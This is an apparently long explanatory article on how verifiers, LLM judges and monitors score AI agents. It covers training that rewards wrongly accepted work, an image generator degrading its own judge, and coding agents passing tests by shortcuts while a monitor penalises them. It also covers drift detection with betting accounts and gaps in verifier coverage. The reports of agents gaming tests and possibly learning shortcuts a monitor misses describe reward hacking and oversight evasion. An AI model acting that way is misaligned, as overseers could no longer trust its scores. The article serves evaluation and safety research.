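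In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks many times and a verifier scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the agent to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The software has no other information about quality, so it reinforces a wrongly accepted attempt as strongly as a good one.

The refund agent from earlier produces 700 good runs in every 1,000, and its judge accepts 95% of good runs and rejects 90% of bad ones. Suppose that the 30 bad runs the judge accepts share a fault it never detects. Training then replaces 200 of the 270 rejected bad runs, half with good runs and half with runs that have the undetected fault.

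| In 1,000 runs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good runs | 700 | 800 |
| Bad runs that the judge rejects | 270 | 70 |
| Bad runs that the judge accepts | 30 | 130 |
| Share of bad runs rejected | 90% | 35% |
| Reported score | 69.5% | 89.0% |

The agent has improved by 10 points, but its score has risen by almost 20. The judge has not changed, but the share of bad runs it rejects has fallen sharply because that share is an average over the kinds of bad run the agent produces. An operator who corrected the score with the old 90% figure would overestimate the agent's true success rate.

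*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical paper on reinforcement learning with automatic verifiers, distinguishes this situation from full reward hacking. It divides the share of outputs that the verifier accepts, p, into those that are correct and those that are not:

p = p_G + p_H

The share of accepted outputs that were wrongly accepted is then q = p_H / p. In the refund example, q rises from 4.3% to 14.6%, but p_G also rises, from 66.5% to 76.0%. The example therefore does not meet the paper's stricter definition of reward hacking, which requires p to rise while p_G falls, so that the agent gets worse as its score improves. It still matters to an operator, because a larger share of the accepted work is bad.

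Experiments have found both a loss of verifier accuracy and a decline in the trained model. On a synthetic task, *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) found that a trained verifier was less accurate on the outputs of a model trained against it than on those of the original model. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) trained models on mathematics problems and used GPT-4o to check 1,000 of their answers at each checkpoint. Near the end of training, the scores GPT-4o gave fell steeply and no longer matched the training reward. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, but it was not used in training, so the model had no opportunity to learn its particular weaknesses.

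*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, similarly recommends scoring each checkpoint with both the training verifier and a panel of verifiers that the robot's control model has never trained against. If the control model has really improved, both scores should rise.

### An image generator that judges its own work

Some image generators can also interpret images, so the same model can make a picture and score how well it matches the prompt. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* trained such models on their own scores. In one version the judge shared the weights that training was changing, and in another it was a frozen copy. A panel of three automated scorers, designed to reflect human preferences, rated the images without influencing the training.

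With the frozen judge, the generator's own scores rose and the panel's scores fell in all five runs. Results on GenEval, a separate benchmark of how well images follow their prompts, fell by 7.6 points. The images still looked normal but departed from the instructions. For example, a cat that belonged at the window faced the viewer instead, and a white truck became a van. With the shared judge, GenEval results fell by 9.4 points, because training had also damaged the judge.

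The researchers also had the judge score a fixed set of good and bad images for the same prompts throughout training. The frozen judge's ability to rank them stayed at 0.812, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the shared judge's fell to 0.630. An anchor set would therefore have shown no change in the frozen judge. Over the same training, however, its correlation with the panel on newly generated images fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Part of that fall may be statistical, since training pushes the judge's scores towards the top of its range and correlations tend to shrink when scores vary less. But the GenEval loss shows that the judge was also rewarding worse images.

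A further experiment tested whether updating the judge regularly would help. Training continued for five rounds of 2,000 steps. Between rounds, the researchers trained the judge on the generator's latest images, using the judge's own verdicts as labels, and then froze it again. Agreement with the panel recovered briefly after each update, but the typical peak fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the fifth.

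### Coding agents that pass tests by shortcuts

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, reports the same problem in agents that repair software, where the verifier is a suite of tests. The tests check the final program but not how the agent produced it, so an agent can pass by finding or exploiting information it should not have used.

The paper says that the rate of such passes "drops from 28.57% to 0.56%". These figures compare two training runs, not one model before and after a repair. In one run, the agent learned from the test results alone. In the other, a monitor also read the full record of each attempt and reduced the reward when it found a suspicious shortcut. The table shows averages over three benchmarks, and its first row is the sum of the next two.

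| Share of attempts | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed, and the monitor flagged a shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed, with no flag | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Flagged, whether or not the attempt passed | 37.8% | 1.3% |

The model trained without the monitor had a test pass rate nearly eight points higher, but the monitor flagged over 40% of its passes. Someone who looked only at the tests would choose this model. During its training, the test pass rate could keep rising while the share of unflagged passes fell, dropping sharply late in the run.

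Training can favour a shortcut even when it is rare. When the team analysed the model's attempts at its training tasks, the most successful kind of shortcut appeared in only 4.3% of attempts. Those attempts passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts. Five other kinds of suspicious behaviour had below-average pass rates, which the team attributes to its earlier work to close known leaks.

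The size of the improvement is uncertain because the same monitor penalised shortcuts during training and counted them afterwards. A model trained to avoid being flagged might stop taking shortcuts, or it might learn some that the monitor misses. The team reduced this risk by having an AI reviewer look for new shortcuts after each training interval and adding recurring ones to the monitor's list, but no independent people counted the shortcuts. A flagged pass can also be a working repair. If an agent copies the right fix, the test result can be correct even though the score overstates the agent's ability to repair bugs unaided.

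### A judge that stayed calibrated

The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as a model's abilities grow. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) provide a possible counterexample in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to solve mathematics problems. A judge of about 26 billion parameters estimated the probability that a solution was correct, without seeing the reference answers, and that probability was the reward.

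A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match the facts, so that about 80% of the solutions it rates at 0.8 are correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor first averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect". They then adjusted the result, p, with a formula that has two constants:

reward = σ(a · logit(p) + b)

The logit turns a probability into a number on an unlimited scale, and σ turns that number back into a probability. The constant b shifts all the estimates up or down, while a makes them more or less extreme. The researchers chose a and b using 1,024 labelled solutions written by other models, and then kept them fixed.

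The judge's probabilities differed from the actual share of correct solutions by an average of 0.074 across 25,600 solutions produced during training. The gap was 0.141 for a judge that used the same underlying model but took its probabilities directly from the model's next-word predictions. The difference between reward and actual correctness stayed stable during training. The small model's accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as when the reward came from the answer key (76.9%). Random rewards raised accuracy by only 0.65 points, which could be chance, so the improvement depended on the judge.

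The result is encouraging, but training lasted only 100 steps and changed the model's accuracy by less than five points, so the judge may never have graded solutions very different from those used to calibrate it. *The Verification Horizon* and *From Accuracy to Robustness* both found the sharpest decline late in training, so a run stopped early enough might have looked healthy in either study. Agnihotri and Kapoor also built the judge they were testing, so their work needs independent replication.

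Using a separate judge probably helped, because training could not alter that judge the way it altered the image generator's shared one. But separation isn't enough, since the coding agents exploited tests that were equally separate. The coding agents also had more ways to exploit their tests, because they could run commands and search for information, while the mathematics model could only write a solution.

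The calibrated judge became less reliable when the problems changed. On the 1,758 training problems that the small model mostly failed at first, the judge gave solutions an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. Any calibration over a mixture of cases carries this risk, because overconfidence on hard problems and underconfidence on easy ones can cancel out. Training with the judge on the hard problems alone still raised the model's accuracy to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% with the answer key, a gap small enough to be due to chance. An agent's developers would need to check calibration separately for each class of task, especially those where the agent usually fails, because false acceptances are most likely there.

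The Qwen team's conclusion is too strong as a general rule. An answer key is also a fixed reward, and it worked at least as well as the judge in these experiments. A fixed verifier can stay useful if it has few errors that the agent can reach, but nobody has such a verifier for most agent tasks.

### Does retraining help if the judge supplies its own labels?

Retraining can help a judge only if it adds information about which outputs are good. Singh and colleagues had a known answer for every mathematics problem, and Kleinkop and colleagues had people's scores. The self-judging image generator had only its own verdicts. If it wrongly accepted a van in place of a truck, the van went into the new training data as a success, and the update reinforced the mistake. Training on recent images may still have helped the judge handle their changed appearance, which would explain why agreement recovered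 for a while after each update.

That explanation is plausible but not proven. The researchers did not run the same five rounds with labels from an outside source, so they could not measure how much of the decline independent labels would have prevented. Their proposed repair was instead to freeze the judge after a short warm-up and send a small share of the images to the outside panel. The panel's scores replaced the judge's for those images and helped to correct the judge's scores for the rest. With the panel scoring only one image in 16, the generator did better on two benchmarks than one trained with an outside judge that scored every image. A small share of independent scores may therefore help a lot, at least when the training software sends the panel the images on which the judge seems to have drifted most.

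Independent information can come from different evidence as well as from a different labeller. The Qwen team's reviewer was also an AI model, but it read the whole record of an attempt, which the tests never examined. This let it find faults that retesting the finished program could not have revealed. Similarly, when the team evaluated web pages, judges that relied on code and screenshots rewarded models for writing longer and longer code, while a judge that assessed recordings of the page in use did not.

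An outside source loses some of its independence once its scores become part of the reward, because the agent can then learn its weaknesses too. In the image study, the panel that had exposed the original failure also supplied the scores for the repair, so it was no longer a neutral check on the repaired generator. The researchers relied instead on GenEval and a second benchmark that they had kept out of training.

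## How can one tell whether the agent or the judge has changed?

A fall in an agent's score does not show what caused it. The refund agent from earlier scores 69.5% with its original judge. If the score drops to 63%, the agent may have got worse, with a true success rate of about 62% instead of 70%. Or the agent may be as good as before, while the judge now accepts only 86% of its good runs instead of 95%. A team that blames the wrong one will either withdraw a good version or keep using a worse one.

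Li proposes a monitor that tries to tell these cases apart while the evaluation is running. The audit that Zhang and Yang recommend compares two known versions of a judge, so it doesn't help when a vendor replaces the model without saying so. Li's monitor uses three sets of scores:

- A cheap judge scores every item.
- A stronger, more expensive judge scores a random sample of the items (30% in Li's main tests).
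- The strong judge also keeps rescoring an anchor set. In the main tests this held 200 outputs with fixed human labels, and the judge rescored a randomly chosen one at every fifth item.

The first two sets track the agent. If the cheap judge gives a batch of refunds an average score of 0.80, and the strong judge's scores average 0.10 lower on the items both judges scored, the corrected estimate is 0.70. The anchors track the judge, because their content and human labels stay the same whatever the agent does.

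Calibration laboratories similarly take repeated measurements of an object of their own, called a check standard. *How are bias and variability controlled?*, from the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists three possible causes of a lasting shift in those readings: a change in the reference standards, in the check standard itself, or in the procedure. Li's claim that only the judge can move the anchor scores is true only if "the judge" includes its prompt, its rubric and the code that reads its verdicts. An anchor alarm means that something in the judging process has changed, and the model is only the first thing to check.

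### The trouble with testing again and again

If an ordinary 5% significance test is used to compare recent anchor readings with the original average each time a new reading arrives, the chance of at least one false alarm grows as the tests accumulate. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, so 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of at least one. Tests on overlapping sets of readings are not independent, so the chance grows more slowly, but it keeps growing.

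Li ran a rolling z-test on simulated streams of 1,200 items. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. In another 60 streams, the judge changed at item 300, and in 16 of them the test had already raised an alarm by then. Li calls this test the industry default but cites no survey of what teams use.

Laboratories usually plot their check-standard readings on a control chart, which has upper and lower limits. The simplest kind, the Shewhart chart, uses only the latest reading. According to NIST, it detects large changes well but is slow to detect changes of half to one standard deviation. A chart of the exponentially weighted moving average, which gives older readings progressively less weight, detects small changes sooner. A change in a judge can matter even if it is well below half a standard deviation, so a monitor has to combine evidence from many readings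 without letting false alarms build up.

### A bet that the judge has changed

Li tests whether the judge has changed with an imaginary betting account, which statisticians call an e-process. Li starts with 1 unit of money and, for each anchor reading, bets that the judge has changed. While the judge stays the same, the bets are fair, so the account doesn't tend to grow. If the judge has changed in the direction of the bet, the account tends to grow, so a large balance is evidence of a change.

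Each reading compares the judge's score, y, with the human label, h, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

This rescaled gap, g, is 0.5 when the judge and the human agree. If the human gave 0.75 and the judge gives 1, it is 0.625. The baseline, q, is the average of g over the whole anchor set when monitoring begins. A judge that has always been harsher than people can still be monitored, even though its baseline is below 0.5, because the bets are only on a change from the baseline.

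An account that bets on a more lenient judge follows this rule after each reading:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(g − q))

Here λ is the size of the bet. With a baseline of 0.5 and λ = 1, a reading of 0.625 multiplies the account by 1.125, and a reading of 0.375 multiplies it by 0.875. A second account uses q − g instead, so it grows when the judge becomes stricter. (Li's text reverses the two directions, but the paper's equation gives this result.) The software sets λ using only earlier readings and caps it so the account can't fall below zero.

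These rules let a team check the account whenever it likes. If the judge stays the same, the chance that the account ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40, however long the monitor runs and however often somebody checks it. This result is known as Ville's inequality. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching 40 would end with more than 1 unit on average, which is impossible in a fair game.

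With R rubric criteria there are 2R accounts, and they have to share the permitted chance of a false alarm, α. The alarm threshold for each account is therefore:

threshold = 2R / α

For one criterion and a 5% limit, the threshold is 2 / 0.05, or 40.

### How long does detection take?

Suppose a judge with one criterion becomes 0.05 more lenient, which is a fifth of a grade on a scale from 0 to 4. The rescaled gap moves by half as much, 0.025. If individual gaps have a standard deviation of 0.15, this shift is only a sixth of a standard deviation. With the best choice of λ, the logarithm of the account grows on average by about the square of the shift divided by twice the variance:

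growth per reading ≈ 0.025² / (2 × 0.15²) ≈ 0.014

readings needed ≈ ln 40 / 0.014 ≈ 270

If one item in ten is an anchor, 270 readings take about 2,700 items, or almost four weeks for a team that evaluates 100 items a day. In that time, an agent just below a pass mark could cross it because the judge has become more lenient. Detecting a shift of 0.10 takes only about 70 readings, while detecting a shift of 0.025 takes over 1,000.

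The estimate is optimistic because it assumes the bet is the right size from the first reading after the change. Li's software calculates the bet from the average of past readings. If 3,000 readings came before the change and the formula uses them all, the next 270 make up only 8% of the average, so the bet is still only about 8% of its best size. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) likewise describes how a betting process that starts at the beginning carries all of its earlier history, which slows its response to a late change. Li's experiments hardly test this, since the judge always changes at item 300, after 60 anchor readings at most.

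One remedy is to keep starting new accounts. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, add up betting processes that begin at successive times, so that some of them always begin close to the change. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) explains one version as the total wealth of many bettors, each of whom starts with 1 unit. If they all place the same bet, the total after reading n is:

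M(n) = e(n) × (M(n − 1) + 1)

The added 1 is the newest bettor's stake, and e(n) is the factor by which the latest reading multiplies everyone's money. As long as nothing has changed, the total grows by at most 1 per reading on average. So if the alarm goes off when the total reaches 10,000, a false alarm will take at least 10,000 readings on average.

Li limits the chance that a false alarm ever happens, while Shin and colleagues accept that one eventually will and limit how often false alarms occur. The second guarantee seems more useful for an evaluation that runs for years. Li cites their work but starts each account only once.

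### Which alarm came first?

The agent has its own betting accounts, which use the scores from the cheap and strong judges. They bet that the agent's average score has fallen more than 0.05 below its starting level. A stricter judge lowers that average too, so an alarm from these accounts doesn't prove that the agent is worse. Li's rule combines it with the anchor alarm and a waiting period of W items, called the guard window:

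- If neither set of accounts raises an alarm, the verdict is that nothing has changed.
- If the anchor alarm comes before the agent alarm, or up to W items after it, or with no agent alarm at all, the verdict is that the judge has changed.
- If the agent alarm comes and no anchor alarm follows within W items, the verdict is that the agent (Li's term is "system") has changed.

With W set to 300, an agent alarm at item 800 remains provisional until item 1,100. This delay leaves time for a slower anchor alarm, but if the agent really is worse, it keeps working for another 300 items unless the team restricts it sooner. After an anchor alarm, the rule has no time limit and attributes every later fall in the score to the judge until the team sets a new baseline.

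Li proves that if only the agent has changed, the chance of wrongly attributing the change to the judge is at most α, however long the guard window is. Li also claims in the conclusion that the chance of the opposite error, attributing a change in the judge to the agent, is at most α. The proofs don't support this, because that chance depends on which alarm goes off first. In one test with only 50 anchors and a reading every 20 items, the monitor attributed 48 of 60 changes in the judge to the agent.

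### What the tests found

Li tested the monitor on 1,498 chatbot replies from HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which people rated each reply on five criteria, and on 1,498 summaries of Reddit posts. Neither set contains agent runs. The software built 60 simulated streams for each condition from saved scores, with α at 10% for each set of accounts. The results therefore show how reliably the monitor detects two particular changes in a judge, but not how well it would detect 60 different changes.

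The first change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by up to 0.07. The monitor detected it in 60 of 60 HelpSteer2 streams and 50 of 60 summary streams. On HelpSteer2, it typically needed 498 items, or about 100 anchor readings, to detect the change. With 50 anchors and a reading every 20 items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 streams on each dataset.

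The monitor never attributed this change to the chatbot, but that was an easy test because the accounts that track the chatbot detect only falling scores, and a more lenient judge raises scores.

The second change was a harder case because the same Gemini model received a stricter prompt, which lowered most of its scores and could therefore set off both alarms. The table shows the verdicts on HelpSteer2 with a guard window of 300 items.

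| What had changed | No alarm | Verdict: replies | Verdict: judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 | 0 | 2 |
| The replies | 17 | 41 | 2 |
| The judge | 0 | 3 | 57 |
| Both | 0 | 7 | 53 |

Li counts 110 of the 120 streams in the last two rows as correct, compared with 91 when the guard window was 50 items. On the summaries, where the stricter prompt lowered scores further, all 120 were correct. (The paper's text says 240, but its results table has two rows of 60.) In 53 of the 110 streams, the replies had also become worse, but the team would have learned only about the judge.

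The second row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on the monitor to catch a failing agent. The replies got worse in 60 streams, and the monitor missed the decline in 17 of them. On the summaries, it missed only two.

Li also ran two older methods, the rolling z-test and the Page–Hinkley test, on the same HelpSteer2 anchor readings. The Page–Hinkley test adds up departures from the normal level and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, which Li set using 60 further streams in which nothing changed.

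| Method | False alarms when nothing changed | Detected the new version | Detected the stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting accounts | 3% | 97% | 97% |
| Rolling z-test | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| Page–Hinkley test | 8% | 8% | 65% |

The 97% for the new version seems to conflict with the 60 of 60 reported earlier, probably because this comparison leaves out alarms that came before the change. Leaving out the z-test's 16 early alarms gives the 73% reported for it.

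On HelpSteer2, the Page–Hinkley test detected the new version no more often than it raised false alarms, so it was useless for that change. It did better on the summaries, where it detected the new version in 40% of streams, compared with 83% for the betting accounts. Li tried only one configuration of the test, and another might work better.

### What the monitor costs

Li estimates that a call to the cheap judge costs an eighth as much as a call to the strong one. Using the cheap judge on every item, the strong judge on 30% of items, and an anchor reading at every fifth item costs about 64% as much as using the strong judge on everything, or roughly $1.00 instead of $1.56 per 1,000 items. A setup with few anchors and little sampling costs 21% as much, but it misses most declines in the system.

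The prices are based on about 600 tokens of input per call, but the record of an agent's run is often far longer. They also exclude the cost of having people label the anchors, which may well be higher than the cost of the judges.

Li also tried raising the strong judge's sampling rate as an account approached its alarm threshold. Without anchors, this method found a mild fault in 47% of streams at 28% of the full cost. A fixed 20% sample found it in 50% of streams at 33% of the cost. The saving is small, and both methods missed the fault in about half of the streams.

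### A fault in one task class

Li keeps a separate account of the system for each criterion in each of six topics, 30 in total on HelpSteer2. To test whether this separation was necessary, Li made only the creative-writing replies less helpful, choosing ones that the strong judge scored low but the cheap judge still scored high. The table compares the separate accounts with a pooled monitor that had one account per criterion across all topics.

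| Fault | Items the strong judge scored | Pooled monitor detected it | Separate accounts detected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| Mild | 30% | 0% | 73% |
| Severe | 20% | 32% | 88% |
| Severe | 30% | 42% | 95% |

The exact percentages mean little because the severe fault was a single very bad reply, repeated, and the mild one drew on just 21 replies. But the difference between the monitors is large, and arithmetic explains it. If the average score on one of six equally common topics falls by 0.30, the overall average falls by 0.05. A pooled monitor that tolerates falls of up to 0.05 will therefore collect no evidence of a problem, however long it runs.

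Separate accounts have a higher alarm threshold because more of them share the permitted chance of a false alarm. On HelpSteer2, the threshold rises from 50 to 300, which requires about 46% more evidence on the logarithmic scale. But when one topic is affected, evidence builds up about six times as fast. Although that topic supplies only a sixth of the readings, the fall within it is six times as large as the average fall across all topics, and the evidence from each reading grows with the square of the fall.

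Li nevertheless pools the anchors across topics, reasoning that a change in the judge probably affects all of them. But Zhang and Yang found that Mistral-Small 3.2's scores collapsed on research proposals and not on code reviews, which suggests that a judge can change on only one kind of task. A pooled anchor set could miss such a change.

Separate anchors for each task class require many more items, though. In the earlier example, one item in ten was an anchor. If six classes share those anchors equally, each class gets one reading every 60 items, and the threshold rises from 40 to 240. Detecting the same 0.05 shift in a single class would take about 24,000 items instead of 2,700. Most teams could maintain separate anchors only for the classes where a mistake would do the most harm.

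### What steady anchors can miss

The anchor accounts track only the average gap, so a judge can change without triggering them. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced 3.1 Pro, the average correctness score on HelpSteer2 moved by less than 0.01, yet 30% of replies got a different score. Some of those differences may be ordinary inconsistency, but Gemma 4's shifts on weak and strong proposals also went in opposite directions and nearly cancelled in the average. A hand-built anchor set nevertheless overstated the overall change in that case. A further account could track the size of the gap regardless of its direction, but Li did not test one.

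Real judges are also less consistent than those in Li's simulations, which replayed one saved score for each anchor. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, a different Li (Jiapeng Li, 2026) had three judges assess the same 100 software patches twice. Each judge gave the same verdict both times on between 86 and 91 of them. Ordinary inconsistency and silent changes by the vendor could both have contributed to the changed verdicts.

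If a judge scores the same item inconsistently, the baseline will be slightly wrong. When a pass-or-fail judge contradicts itself on one item in ten, scoring 200 anchors once typically puts the rescaled baseline off by about 0.008. A long-running monitor would eventually flag this error as a change in the judge, probably after several thousand readings. Scoring every anchor several times at the start would reduce the error.

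Anchors can also leak. HelpSteer2 and its human ratings are public, so a new judge may have been trained on them and so may agree with human raters more on the anchors than on new work. Engineers create the same problem if they revise the judge's prompt until the judge does well on the anchors. Private anchors that nobody uses for tuning are safer.

Anchor labels can also become outdated if people's criteria drift. A judge can then score the anchors exactly as before and still be wrong by the new standard. Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically, after which the baseline has to start again.

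The most serious gap is new kinds of output, since stable scores on old work don't show how accurate a judge is on work unlike it. NIST requires physical check standards to be of the same type as the items in the workload, but an improving agent keeps changing the workload. Jiapeng Li tested three judges on 250 software problems and found that they accepted failed patches from the stronger half of 35 agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed patches from the weaker half on the same problems. Automatic tests decided which patches had failed, and some of those decisions were probably wrong, but the pattern was similar in all three judges.

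A case from the same paper shows how this could make the attribution rule fail. In simulated shop conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 9 percentage points more often than GPT-4o, according to checks of the final database. But GPT-6 Sol, as the judge, scored Claude 17.8 points lower. One reason was that Claude often used a tool and wrote to the customer in the same turn, which the shop's policy forbids but the database check does not cover.

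If a team had replaced GPT-4o with Claude as the agent, the score would have fallen while the anchors stayed steady, and a team following the rule would have attributed the drop to the agent. The agent would have changed, but it would have improved by the database standard. Whether the judge was wrong depends on whether the team cares about that part of the policy.

The rule also cannot separate simultaneous changes in the agent and the judge, because it attributes the change to the judge whenever both alarms go off within the guard window. The team can then use the current judge to rescore saved outputs from before the change and compare their scores with those of recent outputs. If the old outputs score higher, the agent has probably become worse as well. This comparison assumes that the judge is equally accurate on old and new outputs, which the team must check with new human labels.

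*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system that collects such labels every week. People assess about 300 recent explanations of recommendations, with extra weight on newly added titles, where the judge is most likely to make mistakes. The team compares the judge with at least three human raters and allows it more leeway when the raters disagree. During a large online trial, the judge stayed within the human range every week, so the trial did not show how quickly the method would catch a real decline.

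## What does a verifier leave unchecked, and how is that measured?

The monitoring described so far uses verdicts a verifier has already given, so it can't reveal faults in work the verifier never examines. For example, a refund check that ignores the customer's identity can give the same correct-looking verdicts on its anchor set every week while refunds go to the wrong people.

Finding such gaps requires counting, and the result depends heavily on what one counts. Each measure below is a fraction, so it can rise because somebody added checks or shortened the list counted in the denominator.

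| Measure | Formula | What a high figure can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Task coverage | tasks with a verifier ÷ all tasks | Verifiers that check very little |
| Requirement coverage | requirements with a sound check ÷ requirements listed | Requirements that nobody listed |
| Run coverage | runs judged ÷ all runs | Requirements that the verdicts ignore |
| Fault detection | planted faults caught ÷ faults planted | Faults that nobody thought of planting |
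| Situation coverage | kinds of situation tried ÷ kinds on the list | Situations missing from the list |
| Verifier coverage, in actions | consequential actions reliably checked ÷ all consequential actions | Differences in how much harm an action can do |

### Requirements without a check

*Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (November 2026), which introduced the FULL, PARTIAL and BLOCKED grades, measures requirement coverage with unusual care. Its system generates tasks in desktop programs such as spreadsheets and mail clients, and a model writes the verifiers. The model first splits each task into requirements, including what the agent must preserve and which side effects it must avoid, then marks each one as covered, partially observable or unverifiable. The rules forbid weak substitutes, such as checking only that a file exists.

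Across 962 tasks, the checks covered 92.5% of the requirements. The share of tasks that were fully covered could be higher or lower, because the average would be the same if a few tasks were badly covered or if many tasks each lacked one check. The verifiers had 4.82 checks each on average. If each check covers one requirement, the tasks had about 5,000 requirements, 376 of them unchecked, so as many as 39% of tasks could have had an unchecked requirement. Coverage was lowest in programs that expose little of their state, such as the mail client Thunderbird.

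A covered requirement can still get the wrong verdict. People reviewed 400 runs by one agent and agreed with the verifiers on 84.0% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.640. Agreement rose from 81% to 89% over four rounds of new tasks. The disagreements the team audited came mainly from program states that the software had captured incompletely, requirements without a check, and checks that read the wrong field. Only the missing checks would lower the coverage figure.

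The figure also depends on the model that listed the requirements, because a requirement missing from the list doesn't count as a gap. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that many requirements aren't in the task's text. A refund task may only mention the refund, while company policy also requires the agent to ask for confirmation beforehand and report back afterwards. Their system for writing verifiers therefore includes a searchable library of 19,603 rules from finance, law, banking and airlines. The system also tells the model to declare a requirement unchecked instead of inventing a criterion for it.

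The system's verifiers agreed with official verdicts more closely than verifiers written by seven other coding agents using the same underlying model. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the system's kappa was 0.79, against 0.73 for the best of the seven. The library was one of three additions, so it may not explain the higher agreement. Agreement with official verdicts is also a flawed measure of coverage, because a generated verifier scores lower if it enforces a policy that the official verifier ignores. The researchers removed tasks whose official verifiers failed a series of tests, which reduces this problem but can't rule it out.

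A verifier may also check a requirement for only some of the items it applies to. If the rubric requires the agent to reconcile every invoice, a judge may accept evidence about only six of them. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a second prompt that checks whether the cited evidence covers all the instances or only a subset. The judge can award such a criterion only after this check. Evidence about some instances counts as a subset unless there is an indication that it is exhaustive.

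### Tasks without a verifier

*Beyond Task Completion*, an April 2026 paper, calls verifier coverage a "first-class benchmark property", meaning that a benchmark should report it alongside its scores. The paper studies agents that write their own software tools and reuse them in later tasks. It reports 56.2% coverage for adversarial tasks, which involve edge cases and malformed inputs, meaning that 9 of the 16 have a deterministic verifier. The pilot study did not record how many of those nine tasks the agents passed.

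Overall coverage depends on which tasks are counted. The benchmark has verifiers for 51 of the 64 tasks that count towards its strict score if verified, or 79.7%. Including the 24 ungraded warm-up tasks lowers coverage to 58.0%. Another 11 tasks use a mock web service whose verifiers were unfinished, so only 51.5% of all 99 tasks have a verifier. Someone told that a 99-task benchmark has 80% coverage would probably expect about 79 verifiers, not 51.

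The 51 verifiers check the agents' answers but not the tools the agents leave behind. In a rerun of the experiment, the researchers saved 222 of these tools and tried them on inputs the agents had never seen. The tools were meant for general use, but 215 of them (96.8%) got every new input wrong. Tools written by people passed all the same tests, so the tests could be passed. During the runs that produced the faulty tools, the agents still completed 31% to 34% of the verified tasks.

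All of these tools came from one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger model would probably do better. But in a pilot with a Claude Sonnet model, the agent completed 95% of the tasks in one session with a tool that failed on every unseen input. An operator has the same gap if an agent saves scripts, templates or notes for its own later use and the verifier checks only the current answer.

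### Passing by doing nothing

A verifier may check hardly any of a task's requirements. τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, simulates customers of an airline and a shop. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks. The verifier compares the final database with the expected one and, in some tasks, looks for a required piece of text in the agent's replies. If the expected database is the same as the starting one and no text is required, an agent passes without answering the customer.

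An agent that replies with all the data it can find does slightly better, passing 40% and 9.6%, because its replies also match required texts as short as "4". Refusing the request is presumably right in many of these tasks, but the agent still needs to tell a customer that their cancellation was refused.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% on 50 airline tasks, while GPT-5 with medium reasoning scored 30%, less than the agent that does nothing. If the do-nothing agent was scored on the same 50 tasks, 19 of them need no action, and Claude's 27 passes could include anywhere from none to all of those 19. Its success rate on the other 31 could therefore be between 26% (8 of 31) and 87% (27 of 31).

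The database check still catches unwarranted changes, though it doesn't detect when an agent says nothing. GPT-5 passed only 15 tasks, so it must have failed at least four that an idle agent passes, most likely by changing something it should have left alone.

The simplest way to test a verifier is to submit a solution that does nothing, and a more precise way is to plant one fault at a time. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divides long command-line tasks into segments, each with its own verifier. The verifier should reject both the state before its segment begins and the state left by a solution that omits the segment's key step. The researchers replay solutions with parts removed to measure how often this holds. Yin and colleagues instead alter one of a verifier's checks and require the verdict on at least one test case to change. If no verdict changes, the test set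 doesn't show that the check matters.

The refund task from earlier has five requirements, so a tester could make five runs that each break a different one. A state check that reads the refund and ticket statuses should catch two of the five, which matches its 40% requirement coverage. But if the check accepts a refund marked "pending" as well as one marked "processed", it would miss the run with the unprocessed refund and catch only one of the five, although its requirement coverage would still be counted as 40%.

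### Tasks whose parts disagree

*Anchor* (May 2026) traces many such faults to artifact drift, in which the parts of a task become inconsistent with one another. To prevent this, *Anchor* generates the instruction, starting environment, reference solution and verifier from one specification. A business expert describes the rules and the goal, such as meeting every customer's deadline at the lowest cost, and an engineer turns the description into a mathematical program. A solver rejects the proposed task as infeasible or finds an optimal solution, and software produces the four parts from the result.

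The researchers used this method to make ERP-Bench, a set of 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, a program that firms use to manage orders and stock. An agent that did nothing scored zero on every task, and replaying the solver's solution earned full marks on every task. The verifier accepts any final state that obeys the rules and matches the best possible result, so an agent may choose either of two equally good suppliers. The researchers also looked for runs that obeyed every rule but beat the supposed optimum, which would have exposed a mistake in the specification or the verifier, and found none in 16,159 trials.

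In the 15,000 trials behind the main results, agents obeyed all the rules 25.9% of the time and reached the optimal plan 17.4% of the time. If the verifier had checked only the rules, about a third of the plans it passed would not have been optimal. Most of these were probably close to optimal, since runs that obeyed all the rules had an average optimality score of 93.4.

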